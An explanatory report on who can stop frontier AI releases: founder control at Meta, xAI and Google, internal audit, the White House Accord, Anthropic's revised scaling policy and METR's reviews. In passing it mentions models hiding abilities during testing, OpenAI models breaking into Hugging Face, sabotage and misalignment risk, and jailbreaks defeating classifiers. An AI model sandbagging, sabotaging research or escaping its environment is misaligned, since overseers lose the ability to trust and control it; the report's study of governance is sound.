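Leaving out a removal clause does not protect guardians either, as Magnum's changes to the bylaws showed. A clause that is hard to use may protect them better, provided the owner has no easier way to replace them. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter closed off one such way by barring any change to the size of the board without the trust's consent, unless the trust elected at least half of any new directors.

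## Companies controlled by a founder or a parent: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have nobody appointed to protect a mission. Each develops AI inside a company whose directors owe ordinary duties to shareholders, so executives can choose to slow down, but nobody has a mandate to make them. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, which is owned by Alphabet. Alphabet's two founders together hold just over half its votes. Microsoft's shares are widely held, and shareholders could replace its board in an ordinary vote.

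Google, Microsoft and Meta could wait longer than OpenAI or Anthropic because they can pay for AI out of profits from advertising, software and cloud computing. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, calls winning on models "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas he thinks Google could do very well without having the best one. Google's executives could therefore delay a model for safety with less harm to the company, but nothing obliges them to do so.

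### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. As part of the sale, Google agreed to set up an AI ethics board, but it never publicly named the board's members. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they feared that a single company would control the powerful AI they were researching. By May 2021 Google had called off the talks, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021).

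Ben & Jerry's directors got their powers because Unilever had to agree to them before it could buy the company. DeepMind's leaders were asking Google to give up control of a company it had already bought and was funding. Their best threat would have been to leave together, but they would have needed another company to supply computing power, as Microsoft offered to do for OpenAI's staff in 2023.

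Google decides on DeepMind's releases. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the February 2025 version, Google can put a model that reaches one of these levels on general release only after a corporate governance body accepts the written case that it is safe. The framework's examples of such bodies include DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. All the examples are internal, so Google's own managers decide whether the safety case is good enough.

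In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, now runs the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed that and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Hassabis never had the legal authority to refuse Google, but overruling a well-known founder with a Nobel Prize could have been embarrassing. In a memo to staff, Kavukcuoglu promised to build AI responsibly and to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

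Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the same day to start a public benefit corporation called Discovery Loop. Dean said it might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests, which is roughly the freedom DeepMind's founders had wanted. But it will initially depend on Google, which will be one of its investors and supply its cloud computing.

Google most clearly applied its framework to a release in August 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Tests suggested that the model might be approaching the point where it could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Google released it to paying subscribers with extra safeguards. The framework was meant to produce this result, although there is no sign that the safeguards took much time or money.

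Google's long delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 was different, because the model reportedly wasn't good enough to ship. Google unveiled it in May and promised to release it in June, then missed that date and another in mid-July. The engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the company's neglect of coding ability, and some of Axios' sources partly blamed low morale. The delay therefore doesn't show whether Google would hold back a model that was good enough to release.

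DeepMind's employees have tried to restrain the company. In 2018, after staff protested against a military contract, Google promised in writing not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter of protest. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned after months of unsuccessful internal advocacy, and a group in London began campaigning for a union, which Google declined to recognize voluntarily. Only Google's management could enforce the 2018 promise, and they withdrew it when they wanted the business. Anthropic kept similar restrictions, and the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using its products.

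### Microsoft

Microsoft and OpenAI once shared release decisions through a joint Deployment Safety Board, set up to review OpenAI's new models for serious risks before either company released them. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that the safety board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had involved any OpenAI model. It then confirmed that they had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had approved them only afterward.

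OpenAI's directors found out about the tests by chance. The journalist Keach Hagey recounts in *The Optimist* (2025) that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned the tests. Mira Murati's complaint about GPT-4 Turbo concerned the same safety board and contributed to Sam Altman's dismissal.

The Deployment Safety Board was supposed to have a veto, but Microsoft already had the model, the servers and the users, so it could start a test without asking. It did so and faced no known penalty. OpenAI's current Safety and Security Committee would be in a stronger position in a similar dispute, because it is backed by a contract and by two attorneys general who can go to court, though it too would first have to learn about the test.

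Microsoft also builds models of its own. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, staff assess a model's dangerous abilities and recommend whether to deploy it. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision. There is no public record of them holding back one of Microsoft's own models for safety reasons.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of tasks. Models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal reported that month that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and that a revised version was meant to guide development from 2027. That version would govern only how models behave. Someone would still need the authority to stop an executive from launching a model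 that broke the code, and the code does not give anyone that authority.

### Meta and xAI

Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but has around 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed ending this arrangement and have lost every time. He can replace any director, so the board's power to dismiss him is mostly theoretical.

Meta's spending on virtual reality shows how well Zuckerberg's voting control protects him from investors. In 2022 the division responsible lost $13.7 billion, and Meta's shares fell by almost two thirds, partly because investors thought the spending was wasteful. An ordinary chief executive might have been fired, but Zuckerberg kept his job and continued the project, though he also cut costs and laid off 11,000 employees that November. He resisted investors in order to spend more and move faster,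 but the same votes would also let him postpone a model for a year, and no investor could force him to release it.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, the company should not release a model that presents a high risk of catastrophic harm, and should stop developing one that presents a critical risk. Senior managers, all of whom work for Zuckerberg, decide which category a model belongs in. In the best-documented delay at Meta, reported by The Wall Street Journal in May 2025, the company postponed its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. No public record shows Meta withholding a frontier model because of a catastrophic risk.

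Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had dropped that status by May 2024. During this period, Musk was suing OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission. The change at xAI probably made little practical difference to safety, since a public benefit corporation's directors have wide discretion and Musk controlled the company either way, but it removed a legal argument that a director could have used to urge caution.

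SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Musk had about 79% of SpaceX's votes in 2025, so he kept control of xAI after the sale. SpaceX also earns money from rockets and satellites, so it might depend less on the next model than an independent AI company would. No publicly known rule gives anyone but Musk the final say on a release. xAI published a risk management framework in August 2025, but the company itself judges whether a model meets it.

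xAI's launch of Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 is a documented decision to go ahead. The day before, an existing version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and xAI had to delete them. It launched the new model anyway, without publishing a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the omission in public, and xAI published a report in August. In January 2026 xAI did restrict one of Grok's abilities, after people had used it to make sexualized images of real people and regulators in several countries had begun investigating. Those regulators had a power over Musk that his shareholders and directors lacked.

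Founder control therefore makes a company's restraint depend on one person's judgment. A founder who becomes convinced that a model is dangerous can stop it immediately, without fear of being fired. If the founder is wrong, or just wants to win, a director or safety researcher who disagrees can do little except resign. Anthropic's founder share creates a similar risk, although seven people hold it and most of them normally have to agree.

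### Internal audit

Boards without a mission mandate still have a duty to oversee risk, but they rely on executives who may tell directors only what the directors want to hear. To address this, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes internal audit, which banks and most listed companies already use.

An internal audit team checks whether a company's ways of managing risk work. Its members are employees, but the team is organizationally independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Companies often combine internal audit with two other roles in an arrangement called the Three Lines Model. Product teams build the products and are responsible for their risks. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance help the product teams and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors do neither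 job and report to the board on how well both are done. An AI company's safety team would usually be among the specialists.

Suppose Halden, the fictional developer, has finished its eight weeks of repairs, and its safety team reports that the model now refuses 99% of requests to help attack a water supply. An internal auditor asks who wrote the requests rather than repeating the test. The engineers who built the safeguard wrote them, in English, without disguising what they were asking for. The auditor tells the directors that the 99% is accurate but shows very little about how the model would respond to a determined attacker. The directors, who would otherwise have seen only the 99%, can then ask for a better test before they approve the launch.

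Schuett gives several reasons why a developer's tests might mislead its board. Staff may never test for an ability, or a model may behave differently in the laboratory than with customers. People who want to ship a model may explain away a bad result. A model might also learn to hide an ability during testing. Auditors could look for each of these problems, and could sit in on meetings to see whether staff take the safety framework seriously. A company that has promised to pause when its safeguards are inadequate has a strong financial reason to find them adequate, and employees may treat the promise as a formality.

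An employee who feared that managers were ignoring a danger could also take the evidence to internal audit. At OpenAI in 2023, auditors could have checked Ilya Sutskever's accusations against Altman before the board acted on them, although Schuett says it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed.

The evidence for internal audit comes from other industries. Studies link it with stronger financial controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. There is also much less agreement on how to recognize a deceptive model than a false invoice. Schuett accepts that internal audit would slow work down, that management could capture it, and that its value depends on whether auditors can spot bad practices.

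*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of audit. Auditors could test the models, check the systems around them, such as access controls and incident response, or examine how the company makes decisions, including who can override a refusal to release. Testing models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive, can delay a launch and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay valid for longer. Outside evaluators already test models for several developers, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking the decision-making.

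That gap may have mattered at OpenAI before its models broke into Hugging Face. Auditors reviewing the company's incident response might have asked why staff saw no need to stop the suspicious evaluation, and reported the answer directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

Annual audits can also be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company could release three between annual audits. They suggest auditing different risks at different intervals and having a permanent head of audit bring in outside specialists. The auditors would also need access to secret technical material, which creates another way for it to leak.

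The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for checking how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It doesn't require an internal audit team. Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

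### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (2026) first reported that Zuckerberg had the idea and circulated a draft. According to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the lunch at which the others agreed to the accord, but Microsoft did not sign.

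Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four requirements. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and after release. An internal team should check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor should assess the controls separately. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from all of them and make sure problems get fixed.

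On paper, the internal team comes close to what Schuett proposed, because it checks other people's controls and its findings reach the board. It differs mainly in how independent it is.

| | Internal audit, as Schuett proposed it | Internal team under the Accord | Outside auditor under the Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it checks | All of the company's risk management, including how it makes decisions | Whether safety controls work and problems get fixed | Whether safety controls work |
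| Independent of management | Yes, by definition | No stated requirement | Yes, though the company hires it |
| Who receives its findings | The board, usually through its audit committee | A committee of independent directors | The same committee |
| Deadline | None | In place by December 31, 2026 | Hired by December 31, 2026, with no date for finishing |

If the head of the internal team depends on the chief executive for pay and promotion, a finding that delays a launch could damage their career. Internal auditors are also employees, but in a well-designed system the directors have a say in appointing and dismissing the head of audit, so an angry executive can't fire that person alone.

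The Accord had no timetable until December 3, when the White House published dates the six companies had agreed on with its AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to have held a meeting of independent directors to review compliance.

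The new wording is looser than the original. In September the internal team was supposed to check whether controls were working, but in December its job changed to "monitor model safety", which most frontier developers could say their safety teams already do. The dates also limit what the first review can show. A company could hire its auditor on the last day of December and adopt its standards on the last day of January, so the directors might meet before the auditor had anything to report.

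Nobody can fine a company for missing a deadline under the Accord. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that experts, including Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing would be enough, and that the companies were already doing some of what they had promised. Still, a public deadline makes it easy to see which companies have hired an auditor, and the Accord leaves open the possibility that Congress will turn its terms into law.

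The four requirements should help most at a company whose directors can act on bad news but don't receive it, as at OpenAI in 2023. At Meta, by contrast, the independent directors could receive an excellent audit, conclude that a model was unsafe and order a delay, but Zuckerberg has the votes to replace them. They could make that damaging for him by resigning together and publishing their reasons. Musk's votes give him the same power at SpaceX, and Google's directors would need to keep the support of Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Microsoft has no shareholder with that much power, but it hasn't promised its directors an auditor.

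## Anthropic's promise to pause, and how it became conditional on rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any frontier developer. In it, the company promised to stop training and releasing more powerful models whenever it lacked the safeguards to control them. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its policy now requires a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on what rivals are doing.

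### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The 2023 policy was a capacity-matched commitment, a promise to scale only as far as existing capacity can support. The capacity in this case was Anthropic's ability to keep its models from contributing to a catastrophe. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's commitment to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures.

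The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a particular dangerous ability, it needed the safeguards of the next AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without any safeguards. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined. It had promised to work out the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, but dropped that promise on March 31, 2025, less than two months before it first used ASL-3.

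Anthropic had to repeat its tests at least every time a model's effective compute (actual compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning before a model became dangerous, while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the threshold. Suppose a model with 100 units produced no warning. If the tests worked as intended, the threshold was above 600 units, and Anthropic had to test again by 400, before the model could cross it.

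The arithmetic behind the sixfold margin was sound, but Anthropic could not measure the margin. In October 2024 it admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to provide a margin and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It removed the margin. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six.

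The promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

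### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

The policy first had a real effect on a launch in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause mass casualties.

Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. That did not prove a novice could use them to make a weapon, because laboratory work requires skills that a written test does not measure. But since 2024 the policy had required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold. The company felt it could no longer do so, and it turned on the ASL-3 safeguards without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold. Nine months later, after a large trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

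The safeguards included classifiers, smaller models that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Approved biologists could get exemptions. To protect the weights, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its network, so a thief would need much longer to copy a model.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse if the policy had not set a written requirement that everyone knew about. The classifiers needed work from many departments with other priorities, and they annoyed customers when they blocked harmless questions. Holden Karnofsky helped to invent such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the later rewrite. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he has a personal interest in the company's success. His account is plausible,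 although he is unsure that the classifiers were worth the effort.

On May 14, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so it still required protection against a skilled employee who decided on their own to steal a model. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique for defeating a model's safeguards across many requests, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

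That reasoning may well be right, but a promise to wait for adequate safeguards is much weaker if the company can redefine "adequate" the week before a launch. According to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about what the standard required, and stopping the company's own skilled engineers from stealing weights would have been unrealistic in the time available. Under the stricter interpretation, therefore, Anthropic would probably have had to delay Claude Opus 4. The company resolved the disagreement by amending a footnote.

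### What the 2026 rewrite removed

Anthropic had described the old policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, contains no such commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

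Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them. Most of the commitments it dropped concerned future models. ASL-4 had included security strong enough to resist hackers working for a government, and Anthropic turned this into a recommendation to the industry. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and must strengthen them only if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

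One of the thresholds Anthropic removed had come close to applying to Claude Opus 4.6. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the danger of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, it deleted the threshold and kept only a higher one.

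Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8.

| | 2023 policy | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals | The same, with a statement that Anthropic may also pause in other cases |
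| Ability to automate AI research that counts as "highly capable" | No such threshold | Could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or has probably helped to double the pace of progress, with more acceleration likely |
| Choice of outside reviewers for risk reports | No risk reports | Anthropic, after consulting the board and the trust | Anthropic, with the trust's approval; the trust can also request a review |
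| Staff who see the full risk report | No risk reports | All regular-clearance staff | At least 200 employees; other regular-clearance staff see a lightly redacted version |

### When Anthropic must still delay

Both remaining commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

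Doubling the speed of progress is a demanding standard, because growth compounds. Anthropic gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Twice the normal speed would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). In July Anthropic also clarified that a constant pace does not meet the standard, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A model could therefore be doing much of the company's research without triggering either commitment.

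The first commitment applies when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close to having one. Anthropic must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second applies when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument. Anthropic must then match their overall level of safety and delay until it does.

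Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that can replace its research staff, but cannot show that the model won't sabotage its research. If its closest rival is a year behind, Anthropic must wait, but only while its lead remains significant. If instead Halden, the fictional developer, has poor safeguards and will have an equally capable model in two months, Anthropic may go ahead. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead and not every competitor is careful. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause unless it invoked the exception, and Halden's carelessness alone would not have met the original standard for an emergency.

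The obligation therefore does not apply in a close race against a careless competitor, where mistakes are especially likely. It also does not apply when Anthropic is unsure how close its rivals are. In May 2025, uncertainty about a model's abilities was enough to require safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic has to wait only if it has clear or strong evidence about other companies, which keep their unreleased models secret.

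Anthropic can still pause in cases the two commitments do not cover. Since April 2026, it has stated in its policy that it would "strongly consider pausing" in those cases. It described this as a clarification. Executives who want to wait can quote this wording, but it only obliges those who want to proceed to consider pausing.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development and release may continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision afterward. But if Anthropic proceeds largely because its rivals are creating similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report containing this argument.

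In the race against Halden, the requirement for approval would give the trustees something close to a veto, which they lack over ordinary launches. It is probably the best protection in the new policy. Its weakness is that the same two executives write the case for going ahead. If they conclude that the model's own risk is low, they don't need to mention rivals, and the requirement never applies. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust.

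### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. The first was that tests had not shown clearly whether models were dangerous, so crossing a threshold did not persuade other companies or governments to act. The second was that the American government had come to favor competitiveness over safety. The third was that the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cited a report from the research institute RAND, which found that security capable of stopping the best-equipped governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

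Another of Karnofsky's reasons was to remove the temptation to find that models hadn't crossed the next thresholds. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross them within two years. He saw no way to have the required security ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Everyone involved knew that declaring a threshold crossed could badly damage the company, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

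Any if-then commitment that a company enforces on itself creates this temptation. Anthropic weakened it by reducing the penalty for declaring a threshold crossed. It could instead have kept the penalty and given the decision to someone the penalty would not affect, such as an outside evaluator or the trust. Karnofsky would probably object that this would only make a harmful pause more likely, because he thinks the promise was wrong as well as hard to keep.

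Anthropic has replaced the old requirements with a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it intends to be ambitious but achievable. One is to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outside participants in its bug bounty program combined. Missing a goal would embarrass the company but would not stop a launch. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals by starting a set of security research projects and completing an internal report. Meeting those two is not good evidence that it will meet the harder ones.

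Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly, which they preferred. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they valued the new reports, which cover some models the company uses internally but has not released.

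They also thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought intense public scrutiny, whereas a long report that admits a danger and then justifies the release may attract little. They suggested commitments that Anthropic could easily have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. It is hard to reject these suggestions by pointing to rivals, because a vote by seven directors would not make Anthropic fall behind them.

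### What staff had said about the promise

Some critics accept that Anthropic was right to abandon the promise but accuse it of misleading people about how firm the promise was. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from government hackers.

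In a written exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. He also thinks people should have less confidence in the idea behind such policies than he once had.

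Anthropic defends itself by saying that the policy always allowed for revision and always contained an exception. Both points are true, so Anthropic probably didn't break a binding promise, but they don't show that it behaved well. People decided to work for the company, or to stop criticizing it, partly because they believed it would pause. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Most of the evidence is one side's memories of private conversations, but Hubinger's reply was public, and a reader who took it at face value would have expected a pause.

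Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to break the promise, but he expects people to trust its new commitments, and those of other companies, less. He thinks Anthropic has ended an experiment in governing itself and replaced commitments with statements of intent. That slightly overstates the change, since the two conditional commitments remain, but he is right that neither would stop Anthropic in the race it says it is in.

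### Risk reports and outside review

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In each report, the company must estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify that danger. If it goes ahead partly because rivals create similar risks, it must also describe how it compares with those rivals and what it has done to warn the public.

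Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Before any review was required, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published an early assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, together with a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR (2026) then reviewed part of the first full report and found in May that it did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion about the danger of automated AI research.

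Anthropic's second full *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August and covered models up to July 15, including one that Anthropic was using only internally. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, or models pursuing unintended goals, from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, it also revealed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Those classifiers were the main achievement of the old policy. A company can meet an if-then commitment at launch and then fail to keep the safeguard working. The public learned of this failure because Anthropic had to write a report.

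In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which followed on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

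If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, scaling them up will make them less safe unless the safeguards improve. The reviewers described the situation that the 2023 promise was meant for, in which a company may soon be able to build models it cannot control, though they did not say that Anthropic should pause.

Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing that review, but it allowed publication without cuts. On October 15 it had announced closer cooperation with METR. Six METR staff would get nearly the same access to Anthropic's systems as its own risk team, and Anthropic would have no veto over what they published, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

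Two further publications in November showed the value of this access. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the July models posed a low risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator and the company could also disagree about whether a model is "highly capable", and both commitments to delay depend on that judgment.

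Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company used that right to cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. The reason for the cuts is sensible, but readers must now trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, and they cannot check either.

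Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has only the access that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Its published reviews suggest that these ties have not made it timid. But Gyges is right that METR has little power, since it can't delay a model and Anthropic can end the arrangement. METR's findings will restrain Anthropic only if directors, trustees or legislators act on them.

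### Whether a lone pause helps anyone

Anthropic mainly argues that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In its view, it would lose money and influence, and others would build the dangerous models anyway.

As a hypothetical example, suppose releasing Anthropic's next model carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, and a careless rival will soon release one that carries a 4% chance. If the two risks are independent and both companies go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.98 × 0.96), or about 5.9%. If Anthropic pauses, it is 4%. Anthropic therefore can't justify its release just because the rival will go ahead anyway. Staying in the race must also make the rival safer, and would have to cut the rival's risk from 4% to about 2% to break even.

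Anthropic might achieve that through safety research that others copy, or by persuading governments to regulate. A pause could also make the rival more reckless, or leave it with more customers and influence. But these claims about the effects of Anthropic's presence need their own evidence. The best evidence is that 11 companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published its policy, and some now use similar classifiers. Those measures cost them fairly little, and there is much less evidence that Anthropic's example can make a rival accept an expensive one.

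The argument is stronger when different companies' models pose overlapping risks. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so a second dangerous model adds little risk. Anthropic's 2024 exception relied on this reasoning, since it applied when another company had passed a threshold or was about to. But the first company to pass a threshold is the only source of the danger until its rivals catch up. Mowshowitz's main objection to the new policy is that Anthropic may now be that company.

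The length of the pause also matters a great deal. Karnofsky was considering a pause of several years to build defenses against government hackers, and Anthropic would almost certainly have lost its position. A few weeks of extra testing carries less risk. OpenAI withheld a finished model in September 2026 and is still one of the leading developers. Anthropic's reasons for refusing an unlimited pause do not show that it would lose its position by taking a short one.

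Anthropic could also lose its lead by continuing instead of pausing. If it trains a much stronger model before it can protect the weights, a foreign government might steal them and skip years of work. Karnofsky would answer that no reasonable effort could protect the weights adequately. That is a good reason to doubt that a pause would end soon, but it also means a less careful competitor could benefit from Anthropic's progress.

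Karnofsky rejects the idea that a pause would inspire others. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity. He also expects that governments would see Anthropic as raising a false alarm, because nobody could prove the danger was real. Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible signal because Anthropic would have sacrificed so much by pausing. No leading developer has stopped for long enough to test either view. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic might one day be right to pause alone to raise the alarm, if the evidence and the political situation were favorable.

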